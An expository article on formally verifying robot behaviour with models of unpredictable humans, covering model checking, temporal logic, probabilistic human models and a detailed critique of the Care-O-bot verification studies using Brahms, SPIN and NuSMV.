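# Formal verification of robot behaviour with models of unpredictable humans

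## What does it mean to verify a robot together with a person?

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Companies apply it to computer chips, communication protocols and device drivers, and robotics researchers apply it to machines that work close to people. These machines pose a difficulty that chips do not, because whether a robot arm strikes somebody depends partly on where that person goes. Researchers usually handle this by writing a formal description of what the person may do, called a *human model*, and checking the robot and the human model as one system.

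Most of this work concerns either care robots in homes or cobots in factories. A care robot fetches things, gives reminders or physically helps someone who may be old, ill or disabled. A cobot is an industrial robot designed to share its workspace with people, and it holds or passes parts beside a worker. Factories have traditionally protected workers by keeping them physically apart from robots, but workers lose that protection beside a cobot.

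In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) worked through 146 requirements for a care robot that helps a person to dress, all drawn from an analysis of what could go wrong. If the robot loses track of the user, it must stop at once. If the user asks for a garment that they are already wearing, it must tell them so. While it is in detection mode, it must announce this and remind the user not to move the garment around. This last requirement applies only to the robot, so the user may pick up the garment anyway.

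### Why testing is not enough

A test runs the robot against one sequence of human actions. If a task has ten moments at which the person can do any of five things, there are almost ten million possible sequences, even before the timing varies. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) wrote of software in general that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

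A sample of simulated tests can miss a robot's most basic requirements. *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) describes tests of a simulated humanoid torso that hands an object to a person. The person speaks a command, the robot picks up the object and holds it out, and the person speaks again. The robot then senses the person's grip, hand position and gaze, and should let go only if all three are right. The team generated 100 tests by combining human actions at random, and another 100 in which the person was sure to activate the robot. All three signals were never right in the same test, so none of the 200 exercised the most basic requirement, that the robot then release the object. The tests also never exercised the requirement that the robot's hand stay below 250 mm/s if it collides with the person.

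Four further tests, which the team derived from a formal model of the handover, covered both. The robot released the object correctly, but in one test it hit the simulated person above the speed limit. The random tests had already shown that the hand moved too fast. They had not shown that it could hit someone at that speed. (Araiza-Illan and colleagues still see a use for random tests, which can produce situations that no engineer had foreseen.)

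Trials with real robots and people are even slower. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) cites a prediction that an autonomous car would have to drive billions of miles before its safety statistics could be trusted. Wang and Pinto consider field tests necessary at some point, but think simulation and formal verification can reduce the number needed.

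### What a model checker does

The most common method in this field is *model checking*, which automatically checks whether a stated property holds in every run of a finite model. Two groups invented it separately in the early 1980s, and the inventors later explained the main ideas in a joint lecture, *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009).

The model is a graph. Each node is a state, a snapshot of everything the model tracks, such as "gripper closed, hand in the zone". Labels on each state list the facts that are true there. Arrows between states are transitions, the steps that can happen next. A run is a path that begins in the start state and follows the arrows. Runs branch where several arrows leave a state.

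A *property* is a precise requirement on runs. Engineers usually write it in *temporal logic*, which adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p always holds, F p that p holds at some point, X p that p holds at the next step, and p U q that p holds until q does. "The robot never moves while a hand is in the zone" becomes G ¬(moving ∧ hand in zone). This is a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens. A robot that never moves satisfies it, so engineers add liveness properties, such as F (part handed over), which require that something good eventually happens.

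To check a safety property, the model checker begins with the start state, collects every state one step away, then every state one step from those, and continues until a round adds no new states. The search must end because the model is finite. If none of the collected states is bad, no run of any length can reach a bad state, and the property is proved. If the checker finds a bad state, it traces the steps back to the start and returns them as a *counterexample*, a run of the model that breaks the property. Clarke and colleagues remark that some engineers use model checking only for its counterexamples.

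Model size limits the method. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ joint states, so ten components with ten states each may give ten billion. Compact encodings have let checkers handle some very regular models with more than 10¹²⁰ states, but every distinction the analyst adds to the human model still multiplies the total. Continuous quantities are even harder to handle. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of the field by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013), put the limit of techniques at that time at about half a dozen continuous variables. A moving human body has far more, which is one reason human models so often reduce a room to a few zones and a person to a few actions.

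Writing the property to be checked also takes a good deal of judgement, before any search begins. Chakraborty and colleagues turned their 146 dressing requirements into 117 distinct formal ones, using a NASA tool that translates structured English into temporal logic. Some responses were originally required to be "timely", which a specialist in robot dressing defined as within five time steps in one requirement and within 30 seconds in another. Detecting collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9, so a robot that met the formal requirement could still miss one potential collision in ten. The specialist based these figures on experience in the laboratory.

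### The form of the guarantee

A robot's controller, the program that selects its next action, cannot be searched in this way on its own, because the action it selects depends on sensor readings, which depend on the world. The analyst therefore supplies an *environment model*, a description of everything outside the controller: people, sensors, rooms and objects. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the resulting claim as E, M ⊨ P, which means that system M satisfies property P in environment E. Including E in the formula makes the assumptions explicit. When the robot works near somebody, the most doubtful part of E is the human model, H, and every positive result takes the form "if the person behaves as in H, then the property holds". The proof does not show whether the property holds when the person does something outside H.

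What verification can establish depends on how much human behaviour H allows. If H allows everything real people do and more, and the rest of the model is sound, then any safety property that holds in the model also holds in reality, because the search has covered every real run. But it can also produce false alarms, counterexamples in which the person does something no real person would do. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, think that for a system such as a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, such a broad model would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice. A narrower H produces fewer false alarms, but if it leaves out something people really do, the checker can report that a dangerous robot is safe.

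The search cannot show whether H is faithful. Wing concedes that the analyst must start by assuming that E and P are correct, and may have to revise them later. Wang and Pinto explain why the human part of E is the hardest to get right. Engineers can model the machine because they are designing it, and knowledge of the application helps them model the physical surroundings, but a model of the person has to draw on psychology, neurology and sociology, much of which is hard to state formally.

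As a partial remedy, Seshia and colleagues suggest basing the proof on assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs. A sensor can check that a person stays more than a metre away, but not as easily that the person has understood what a flashing light means. Monitoring also detects a failure only after an assumption has been broken, when the robot may have little time to respond.

### One robot and three people

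A small example shows how much the result depends on the human model. A robot is either idle or moving, and a person is either away or near, which gives four joint states. At the start the robot is idle and the person is away, and at each step one of the two may change. As a precaution, the controller lets the robot start moving only when the person is away. The property to verify is G ¬(moving ∧ near), which means the robot is never moving while the person is near.

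Suppose first that H describes a person who always waits, coming and going while the robot is idle but never approaching while it is moving. From the start state, (idle, away), the checker reaches (moving, away) if the robot starts and (idle, near) if the person approaches. From (moving, away), the only possible change is that the robot stops. From (idle, near), the only possible change is that the person leaves, because the precaution keeps the robot still. Both changes lead back to the start state. The search therefore ends with three states, and the bad state, (moving, near), is not among them, so the property holds.

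If the person can instead approach at any time, the model lists both staying away and stepping in as possible next steps, with no probability attached to either. This is called *nondeterminism*. It adds a transition from (moving, away) to (moving, near), and the same controller that passed before now fails the property. The counterexample has two steps, in which the robot starts and then the person steps in. A cleverer controller would not help, since any robot that ever moves gives an unrestricted person the chance to step in. The engineer has to restrict what the person can do or settle for a weaker property, such as G ((moving ∧ near) → X idle), which requires that whenever the person is near a moving robot, the robot is idle one step later. If the robot can brake within one step, a controller can satisfy this even when the person is unrestricted. Whether it prevents harm depends on what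 can happen during that step.

In the last version of H, the person steps in with probability 0.1 at each step while the robot is moving, independently of what happened before. The person stays away for ten moving steps in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the property is broken within ten steps with probability of about 0.65. This probability passes 99 per cent after 44 moving steps and approaches certainty as the robot keeps moving. Requiring that the property never be broken is therefore unrealistic, and it is more useful to ask how likely a violation is within a time limit. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes a logic that can express such requirements, for example that the probability of reaching a bad state within k steps be at most p. For the ten-step risk to fall to 1 per cent, the probability of the person stepping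 in would have to be about 0.001 per step.

The assumption of independence matters as much as the 0.1. Suppose instead that one person in ten steps in at the first moving step and the other nine never do. Recording only the first moving step would still give 0.1, but the probability of a breach within ten steps would be 0.1 rather than 0.65. A result for a free person needs no measurements and covers both populations, but it cannot distinguish a rare accident from a daily one.

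Many models combine free choice with probability. In a *Markov decision process*, the controller chooses actions and the outcomes follow given probabilities. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, call models with probabilities essential in robotics, partly because people are present. The same mathematics works when the person makes some of the choices. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, modelled a human as a Markov decision process and deliberately left part of the behaviour unspecified.

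In the small example, the person might be attentive or distracted at each moving step, and step in with probability 0.01 or 0.1 accordingly. If the model does not specify which, the checker computes the lowest and highest risk over every possible pattern of attention. Over ten steps, these are about 0.10, for a person who is always attentive, and 0.65, for one who is always distracted. Models too large for exact calculation can be analysed with statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from many simulated runs. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used it for a robot that leads a patient along a hospital corridor.

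### Where the human models came from

Researchers were checking people together with machines well before they did so with mobile robots. Bolton and colleagues review this older work, which dealt with aircraft autopilots, infusion pumps, cash machines and cruise controls. Much of it concerned mode confusion, in which the operator loses track of what state the automation is in. In one study, researchers modelled an infusion pump with three screen messages meant to show that medicine was flowing. They checked whether one of the three was displayed whenever the pump was delivering, and only then. The check failed, and the counterexample showed that the user could press a function key during delivery that replaced the message with a different one.

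In all these cases the person acted through buttons and learned about the machine from a display. An autopilot, for example, could not run into the pilot. For this reason Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, leaves pure interface studies out of a review of human models for shared workspaces. A model for that purpose has to represent where the person is as well as which button they press. Robotics was slow to take up such models. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) reports "very few examples" of formal specifications in its field, and Lestingi and colleagues observed in the same year that most formal work on robots dealt with the robot's own internals. One exception they list is a study of the Care-O-bot, a home assistant robot, in a laboratory fitted out as a house.

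Askarpour sorts the available human models into three overlapping traditions: cognitive, task-analytic and probabilistic.

Cognitive models describe the knowledge and reasoning behind what a person does. Two of the best known are SOAR, which reproduces reasoning with short-term and long-term memory, and ACT-R, which simulates perception, learning and memory and separates facts from know-how. Both can help explain why people make mistakes, such as trusting a machine too much. Neither comes in a form that a model checker accepts, so someone trained in these systems has to translate them and then reduce them to avoid an explosion of states. Askarpour found that the existing translations were tied to a single case or relied on arbitrary simplifications. SOAR is also limited for robotics because its simulated person performs one operation at a time, whereas a real worker may signal to the robot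 while walking towards it.

Programmable user models belong to the same tradition but are better suited to model checking. They consist of goals, actions and rules for when a person will pursue which goal, and they treat the decision to act and the act itself as separate events. Bolton and colleagues describe one by Curzon and colleagues, of a customer at a cash machine whose main goal is to get cash and whose lesser goals include getting the card back. The analysis found a run in which the customer takes the cash, considers the task finished and leaves without the card. This error followed from the goals and rules without anyone having written it into the model, which is the main attraction of cognitive models. Curzon and colleagues then changed the design so that the customer must take the card before the cash comes out, and proved that this removed the fault. However, programmable user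 models are large, and each simplified version suits only one application, so Askarpour judges that adapting them to a new robot takes considerable work, though less than adapting SOAR or ACT-R.

A task-analytic model describes what a person does but not why. It divides a job into activities, sub-activities and single actions, with conditions for when each may begin. It normally describes the job done properly, but it can still expose a fault, as in a study by Bolton and colleagues of a driver using cruise control. The driver sets the cruise speed, accelerates to get ahead of a merging car, and later lifts their foot from the pedal because the traffic light is red. The car slows to the cruise speed, holds it, and runs the light, even though all the driver's actions were part of the normal task. A task-analytic model applies only to the job it was written for, and it can be very large when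 several people work together. The analyst also has to add any mistakes to the model, usually as error phenotypes, which are the visible forms of human mistakes, such as omission or repetition.

Probabilistic models are attractive partly because they could save money. Askarpour imagines a human action that has a probability far below 0.001 per cent and leads to a hazard that is very expensive to guard against. Engineers who knew that probability could reasonably choose a cheaper protection, but they need data to estimate it. Position data from phones and cameras show a person crossing a room, but not placing an object in a gripper. Two of the datasets in Askarpour's review cover whole-body movements but omit assembly and screw-driving, which are much of what people do beside a cobot. One model does suit collaboration with a robot, but it assumes that the person performs every step correctly.

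Askarpour's summary table has about thirty rows, each covering one approach or a small group of related ones. Only one row combines a fully formal model with a clear mark of suitability for human-robot collaboration, and it covers Askarpour's own earlier work, a task-analytic model with errors added. A reviewer rating their own work is not fully neutral, and many of the other rows have a question mark, meaning "not explored", rather than a cross, meaning "unsuitable".

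## How was a home care robot verified with a model of its resident?

Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, designed the Care-O-bot as a kind of butler for the home. The robot has an arm with a three-fingered gripper, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) used model checking to verify how one of these robots decides what to do in a house with a single resident. The study extends *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2014), which used one simple model of the human. The 2015 study used four human models and checked the same four properties with each, so it shows what a more detailed human model can add to a proof.

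The work was part of a British project on trustworthy robotic assistants. Dixon describes the project's three branches in *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants-Part 1*. The University of Liverpool did the formal verification, the Bristol Robotics Laboratory tested robots in simulation, and the University of Hertfordshire ran experiments with real visitors to its house.

### The house and its rules

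The Robot House is a three-bedroom suburban house near Hatfield that the University of Hertfordshire uses for research. It has ordinary furniture and 59 sensors, which detect things like an open fridge, a flushed toilet, pressure on a sofa seat or the television's power use.

The robot's software has two levels. The lower level handles movement by locating the robot, planning a path and steering around obstacles. The upper level selects the next task using a database of 31 default rules, which cover tasks such as answering the doorbell, warning that the fridge door is open and reminding the resident to take medicine. Each rule has a condition and a list of actions to carry out when the condition is true. Webster and colleagues verified only the upper level. When the robot moves to the kitchen, for example, their model leaves out the path and any obstacles and places the robot there once the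 move is over.

One of the simplest rules lowers the tray when it is raised and empty. The table shows each part of this rule in the robot's database and in Brahms, the language the team translated the rules into.

| Part of the rule | Robot's database | Brahms |
|---|---|---|
| If the tray is raised | `sensorId=500 AND value = 1` | `knownval(current.trayIsRaised = true)` |
| and the tray is empty | `sensorId=504 AND value = 1` | `knownval(current.trayIsEmpty = true)` |
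| turn the light yellow | `light,0,yellow` | `conclude((current.lightColour = current.colourYellow))` |
| lower the tray and wait | `tray,0,down,,wait` | `lowerTray(); wait();` |
| turn the light white and wait | `light,0,white,,wait` | `conclude((current.lightColour = current.colourWhite)); wait();` |
| record that the tray is no longer raised | `cond,0,500,0` | `conclude((current.trayIsRaised = false))` |
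| record that the tray is lowered | `cond,0,501,1` | `conclude((current.trayIsLowered = true))` |

A yellow light means the robot is moving, and a white light means it has stopped. The waits keep the light from turning white too early. In Brahms, `lowerTray()` is only a name and a duration, and the last two lines then record that the tray is down, so the tray can never jam halfway in the model.

Most rules became a single *workframe*, the Brahms term for a list of things to do when a condition holds. Rules in which the robot asks the resident a question needed several. When somebody is watching television, for example, the robot goes to the sofa and asks whether they would like to watch together. A tablet offers three answers: watch television, go back to the charging station, or carry on with the current task. One workframe makes the robot ask the question, and others handle the answers.

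### From Brahms to the model checker

The team used the model checker SPIN, which accepts models written in a language called PROMELA. To avoid writing the PROMELA by hand, they used Brahms, a language for simulating people and machines at work. NASA has used Brahms to model teams of astronauts and robots exploring other planets. Using Brahms saved work because its workframes closely resemble the robot's rules, and a program that translates Brahms into PROMELA already existed.

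Model checking requires an exact definition of what each instruction means, and nobody had written one for Brahms, which was built to simulate one run at a time. To make the translator possible, Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues supplied the first formal semantics, a set of precise rules for how each step changes the state of the simulation. Brahms was proprietary and they could not see its source code, so they ran Brahms programs, watched the output and worked out the rules from that, as Stocker (2013) recounts in *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*. Sierhuis had designed Brahms and could settle doubtful points, and NASA engineers who used it regularly confirmed the result. *Verifying Brahms Human-Robot Teamwork Models* (Stocker, Dennis and colleagues, 2012) then presented the translator.

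The translator reads a Brahms model into Java data structures and writes PROMELA from these. Each agent, whether a person, a robot or the house, becomes a separate process, and a scheduler gives them turns. On its turn, an agent updates its beliefs, picks the active workframe with the highest priority and reports how long its current activity will last. Once every agent has done this, the scheduler moves the clock forward to the end of the shortest activity. Because the agents act in a fixed order, SPIN does not have to explore every possible order.

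Nobody has proved that the PROMELA code behaves exactly like the Brahms model. Stocker ran both as simulations and compared what changed and when, but could check only a few runs of the largest models. Dixon, in *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants-Part 2*, notes that a formal proof would require the Brahms source code. Every result about the Care-O-bot therefore depends on the translator as well as the human model.

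Brahms stores most of what an agent knows as *beliefs*, which are values that can differ from the facts they describe. Agents can also have beliefs about each other's beliefs. In PROMELA, each statement becomes an array of true-or-false values with one entry for each agent. `Person_guiGoToKitchen[person]` records whether the resident believes they have told the robot to go to the kitchen, and `Person_guiGoToKitchen[cob]` records whether the Care-O-bot believes that the resident believes this. If the resident pressed the button and the message got lost, the first entry would be true and the second false.

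### A trial run with an invented household

Stocker tested the translator on an invented household before anyone applied it to the Care-O-bot. Bob, who has dementia, lives with a helper robot in a house that monitors where he is, and a care worker comes when called. Bob mostly watches television, but sometimes he gets hungry and asks for food, or goes to the toilet, where he may forget to flush or wash his hands. A fire may also break out. The robot puts his medicine on a tray and checks every hour whether he has taken it. If two reminders fail, the robot tells the house, which calls the care worker.

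SPIN proved nine properties of this household, each in 30 seconds to 14 minutes. One was that Bob's food arrives within an hour of his asking for it. Stocker also included a deliberately false property to check that the system did not approve everything, and SPIN found a counterexample after seven minutes. Another property required the care worker to reach Bob within two hours of the house's call. It held as long as the care worker's other duties took less than two hours, as expected, since the model care worker sets off as soon as those duties are done.

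Several of the formulas are weaker than the requirements they represent. "The robot collects the dishes" became "the robot is at the dishwasher", on the grounds that the robot goes there for no other reason. "Bob takes his medicine" became "the care worker is at Bob's chair", because the model assumes the care worker always succeeds in giving it to him. These substitutes are reasonable if their assumptions hold, but SPIN does not check those assumptions.

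Stocker acknowledges that human behaviour can be "unpredictable and irrational", so no model is guaranteed to represent a person in every situation. The aim was to verify the household's procedures on the assumption that people act typically and rationally, which is a lot to assume of someone with dementia.

### The four properties

The Care-O-bot study replaced the invented robot with rules taken from a real one. Webster and colleagues checked four properties:

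- If the robot believes that the resident has told it to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the robot believes that the resident has told it to go to the living-room sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone has occupied the sofa for at least an hour with the television on, and the robot has not yet asked about television, it eventually goes to the sofa and asks whether they want to watch.
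- If it is 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that medicine is due.

With B_x read as "x believes that", the kitchen property is

G (B_robot B_resident (robot told to go to kitchen) → F B_robot (robot in kitchen)).

The operator F sets no deadline, so a robot that arrived in the kitchen three hours after the order would satisfy the property, even though that would probably be too late to be useful to the resident.

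### The first model resident

The scenario runs from noon to 9 p.m. Each hour, the model resident does one of six things: sits down to watch television, moves to the living room, moves to the kitchen, sends the robot to the kitchen, sends it to the living room, or does nothing. At 5 p.m. the resident needs to take medicine.

In Brahms, these options are five workframes in order of priority. The top one takes effect with a given probability and otherwise fails. If it fails, Brahms tries the next one, and if all five fail, the resident does nothing that hour. A Brahms simulation draws the outcome at random, but Stocker's semantics leaves out these probabilities, so SPIN treats the resident's choice as nondeterministic.

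The robot's rules always give the same response to the same situation, so all the branching in the model comes from the robot's surroundings, mainly the resident. The resident makes nine hourly choices among six options in an afternoon, which allows about ten million sequences, but many of these pass through the same states. SPIN found that all four properties held. Each check took 302,160 states and about ten seconds, except the one for the television property, which took 576,317 states and 18 seconds.

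The 2014 version stopped at 6 p.m. and needed 10 to 12 gigabytes of memory on a laptop with 16. Webster and colleagues expected that adding more rules would exhaust the memory. A more compact way of storing states later cut this to 0.4 gigabytes, which left enough memory for a more detailed model of the resident. Webster and colleagues had already called the person in their model "basic", since a real resident can do far more than five things.

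### Three more detailed residents

To get better data, the team used a log of a real person's activities. The person lived in the Robot House for about four days and 11 hours in May 2013 while software inferred their activities from the sensors. It classified the person as in bed when there was pressure on the bed, and as asleep if the bedroom lamp had then been off for five seconds. Someone lying awake in the dark would therefore also be classified as asleep. The log has 569 entries, each marking the start or end of an activity such as preparing a hot drink or watching television.

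The team first replayed the log exactly. Each entry became an event at the same moment in the model, so the modelled resident made no choices. Brahms simulated the whole stay in ten seconds, but SPIN could not check it because the translator gives symbolic names to each agent's states, and SPIN allows at most 255 such names in one declaration. With more than 500 new workframes, the model exceeded that limit. The longest piece that fitted within it was the first 21 hours, about a fifth of the stay, from 11 p.m. on 19 May to about 8 p.m. the next day. All four properties held in that piece, and each check took less than nine seconds.

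A replay loses the main advantage of model checking because it covers only one run. Webster and colleagues suggest comparing it with the real robot's behaviour over the same 21 hours, and correcting the model if the two differ. They do not report having done this.

For the next version, the team took the 22 activities in the log but let the resident choose freely among them. They also added four options from the original model that the log lacked, for a total of 26. The number of states rose to between 1.1 and 1.3 million, and each property took a little under two minutes to check.

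This resident could do only one thing at a time, whereas the person in the log often did several. At 5:25 one morning, for example, they entered the bathroom, used the toilet for about a minute and left, so "in bathroom" and "using toilet" overlapped. The team therefore wrote a program that found every set of activities going on at the same moment in the log and turned each set into one combined activity. The program produced 133 of these, such as "sitting in the dining area, having a meal and taking medicine". SPIN now needed over four million states and about 14 minutes for each property, and again found no errors.

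| Model resident | What the resident does | States per property | Seconds per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | one of 6 options each hour | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 |
| Replay | repeats 21 hours of the log | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 |
| Single activities | chooses among 26 | 1,122,836 to 1,300,161 | 104 to 111 |
| Combined activities | chooses among 133 | 4,248,201 to 4,587,998 | 848 to 872 |

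Twenty-two activities can form more than four million sets, most of them absurd, but the model allows only the 133 combinations that one person showed in less than a week. If that person never made a hot drink with the television on, the model resident never does either. The published workframe for the dining-area combination also lets the resident consider that combination only once, and only before 5 p.m.

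### What the proofs leave out

All four properties are about beliefs, but Webster and colleagues assume that the sensors are completely accurate, so every agent believes whatever is true. This rules out the lost message from the earlier example. It also rules out the robot stopping in the hallway while its software records it as being in the kitchen. A real robot with that error would satisfy the kitchen property, because the formula only requires the robot to believe it is there. Faulty sensors could have been modelled, since the translator already stores each agent's beliefs separately, but they would have added branches to a model that had recently filled most of a laptop's memory.

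The model resident also always accepts when the robot offers to watch television together. The television property ends with the robot's question, so the answer cannot make it false on that occasion, but the check never reaches the states that follow a refusal. If the rule for "go back to the charging station" contained a mistake that later stopped the robot from obeying orders, SPIN would not find it. Letting the resident choose any of the three answers would have added only two branches at that point.

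The medicine property has the largest gap between what the team proved and what a resident needs. The original requirement is that the robot should remind the resident to take medicine at the right time, but the formula only requires the robot to believe that medicine is due. It does not require the robot to say anything, or the resident to hear the reminder and take the medicine. Yet the paper later describes the result as showing that the robot will always remind the person at 5 p.m. Other rules may well ensure that the reminder follows, but this property does not prove it. The gap matters because Dixon lists a missed medicine reminder among the failures that raise legal and ethical questions.

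The log records the resident taking medicine, so the model with combined activities includes it, but none of the four properties refers to it. In that model the resident can take medicine with a meal before 5 p.m., but the property still requires the robot to conclude at 5 p.m. that medicine is due. If this were the same dose, a robot that correctly detected that the resident had taken it would fail the check, and one that prompted them to take it again would pass. A better property would require the robot to remind the resident within some fixed time if they have not taken the 5 p.m. dose, and not to remind them if they have.

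None of the properties concerns physical harm or its possible causes, such as collisions, spilled drinks or a robot blocking a doorway. Most of these depend on the lower level of software that the model leaves out. The results support the claim that the robot's rules lead it to follow two orders, offer company and notice the time. Webster and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that each model gives some assurance that the Care-O-bot is "safe for use by a single person". But they acknowledge that they checked only a small part of the robot's requirements, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

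### Are four models better than one?

Webster and colleagues argue that the four models together give more assurance than any one of them, because each represents the resident's unpredictability differently. This argument would be strong if the models tended to miss different faults. Suppose each model had a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular fault. If these chances were independent, all four would miss it with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. If the models always missed the same faults, the probability would stay at 20 per cent however many models the team built.

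The four models share the same robot rules, translator, perfect sensors and four properties, and three of them draw on the same person's stay. They do not all cover the same behaviour. For example, the replay includes a night and a morning that the afternoon scenario leaves out. But where one model includes every run of another, a property proved in the larger model also holds in the smaller one, so a second proof is redundant.

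Each free-choice model had more states than the last, but it was a harder test only if the new activities affected the robot. In the original model, the resident's choices reach the robot or the house as messages. In the published workframe for the dining-area combination, only the resident's own values change, such as "having a meal". Unless one of the robot's rules reads those values, the robot behaves as it would if the resident had done nothing, but SPIN still counts each new combination of values as a new state. Stocker found that the translator also produced surplus states that differed only in things like loop counters, not in anything about the household. Dixon reports that grouping lines of code together removed 25 to 33 per cent of the states.

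A property that begins with "if" also holds when its condition never comes true, so the kitchen property holds for a resident who never sends the robot to the kitchen. The four original options missing from the log probably included the two orders to the robot, since a resident gives these on a screen and the log came from the house's sensors. If so, the properties about orders held in the replay only because nobody gave one. The team put the missing options back for the model with 26 activities, but does not say whether it did so for the one with 133. A standard safeguard is to use the model checker to find a run in which the condition comes true, but the team reports no such check.

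More varied household activity could still expose some faults, such as a rule that misfires when the resident cooks and watches television at once, but not faults that need a second person or a ringing doorbell. Webster and colleagues mentioned both in 2014 and 2015 as things a more realistic model should include, but the three refinements add neither. The robot also rarely has to choose between competing demands when the resident does one thing an hour. The real robot ranks its behaviours by priority and can interrupt some to start others, but the original Brahms model left this out. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues included the priorities, the interruptions and the doorbell in a second verification of the same robot and got very different results.

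## Why did properties proved with one model fail with another?

For the second verification, Dixon and colleagues wrote the model by hand in the input language of NuSMV, another model checker. It has 130,593 reachable states, about a fifth as many as Webster and colleagues' 2014 model, although far more can happen in it. The team attributed the smaller size to skipping Brahms, which had added states that the robot's rules did not need, and to dropping short delays such as "wait for five seconds". With this model, they could no longer prove any of the four properties that had held in the first model.

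### Sensors in place of a resident

The second model has no explicit resident. Instead, four sensor readings may change at any step: whether the television is on, whether somebody is on the sofa, whether the fridge door is open and whether the doorbell is ringing. The choices on the robot's screen also vary freely. The readings change independently, so the doorbell can ring just as the fridge opens and somebody sits down on the sofa.

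Several rules can therefore apply at once, and the model chooses among them as the real robot does. Each rule has a priority between 0 and 90, and the robot runs the applicable rule with the highest priority. Once started, a rule runs to the end unless it is interruptible and a higher-priority rule cuts it short.

| Rule | Priority | Interruptible |
|---|---|---|
| Check the doorbell | 80 | no |
| Answer the doorbell | 70 | no |
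| Warn that the fridge door is open | 60 | no |
| Remind the resident of the 5 p.m. medicine | 50 | yes |
| Go to the kitchen | 40 | yes |
| Go to the sofa | 40 | yes |
| Offer to watch television | 30 | yes |

The team checked seven properties, each in 6 to 13 seconds.

| | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the fridge door is open and the robot has not yet warned about it, the robot eventually goes to the living room and later gives the warning. | false |
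| 2 | The same, if the robot has also selected the fridge warning as its next task. | true |
| 3 | If the resident tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually gets there. | false |
| 4 | The same, if the robot also selects the kitchen task at some point. | false |
| 5 | If somebody is on the sofa with the television on, and the robot's goal of watching television has been off for an hour, it eventually goes to the sofa and offers to watch. | false |
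| 6 | If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the software later records this. | true |
| 7 | If the robot is on the kitchen task and not moving its tray, and the conditions for a fridge warning come true, it drops the kitchen task at the next step. | true |

Properties 3 and 5 correspond to the kitchen and television properties from the first study. The three properties that hold mostly concern how the robot schedules its tasks. Property 2, for example, guarantees a fridge warning only after the robot has selected that task. Dixon (2020), in *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, calls such properties a sanity check and would have preferred ones based on the robot's requirements.

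All seven results matched the team's predictions. The team ran the reported checks with counterexamples switched off, so its explanations of the four failures come from reading the rules rather than from counterexamples generated by NuSMV.

### Two ways to lose an order

Dixon's *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants* gives the kitchen rule in full, which makes it possible to construct a failing run. When the resident presses the kitchen button, the software sets a flag, and the rule applies while the flag stays set. The robot turns its light yellow, lowers its tray, drives to the kitchen entrance, raises the tray, turns its light white and only then clears the flag. If the doorbell rings before the robot arrives, the robot breaks off its trip, because answering the door has priority 70 and the kitchen rule only 40.

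If the doorbell rule does not change the kitchen flag, a single ring only delays the robot. The flag is still set after the robot has dealt with the door, so the robot sets off for the kitchen again. It never reaches the kitchen only if the bell interrupts every attempt, which the model allows because the doorbell can ring at every step. A counterexample to an "eventually" property must be infinite like this, because after any finite run the robot might still arrive. Model checkers present such a counterexample as a path that ends in a loop.

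The robot can lose an order to go to the sofa much more easily. Suppose someone takes out the milk, leaves the fridge open and tells the robot to go to the sofa. The real robot's fridge rule applies once the door has been open for more than 30 seconds. If the robot is still on its way then, it stops, warns about the open fridge in the living room, and clears the flags for the charger, the table and the sofa. Assuming the sofa rule works like the kitchen rule, the order is now lost, and the screen offers only two options: sending the robot to the kitchen or having it wait where it is.

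This run can occur with just one forgetful resident, without endless ringing. The designers may have wanted this behaviour, since an open fridge could matter more than the robot's position. The resident in the first model never opened the fridge, so the earlier proof about sofa orders did not cover this case.

### What caused the failures?

The human model was not the only thing that changed between the studies, so we can't conclude from the failures alone that the first study's proofs depended on an oversimplified model of the resident.

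| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | one of six options each hour | no explicit resident; sensors and screen choices vary freely |
| Doorbell | never rings | can ring at any step |
| Priorities and interruptions | absent | present |
| Period covered | one afternoon | no end |
| Route to the checker | Brahms, then a translator, then SPIN | NuSMV, by hand |

Dixon and colleagues attribute the failures to higher-priority rules, which can run instead of the rule in the property or interrupt it. This requires two of the changes together, because the household has to trigger more than one rule at once and the robot has to favour the other rule. In the first model, only one rule could apply at a time, so priorities would have had almost no effect even if the team had included them.

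Properties 2 and 4 give some further evidence. In both, the robot has selected the task and the household is equally unrestricted. The fridge warning, which nothing can interrupt, always finishes, but the trip to the kitchen may not. So in an unrestricted household, interruptions alone can stop the robot from carrying out the order. The comparison does not show whether they could also do so with a more restricted resident.

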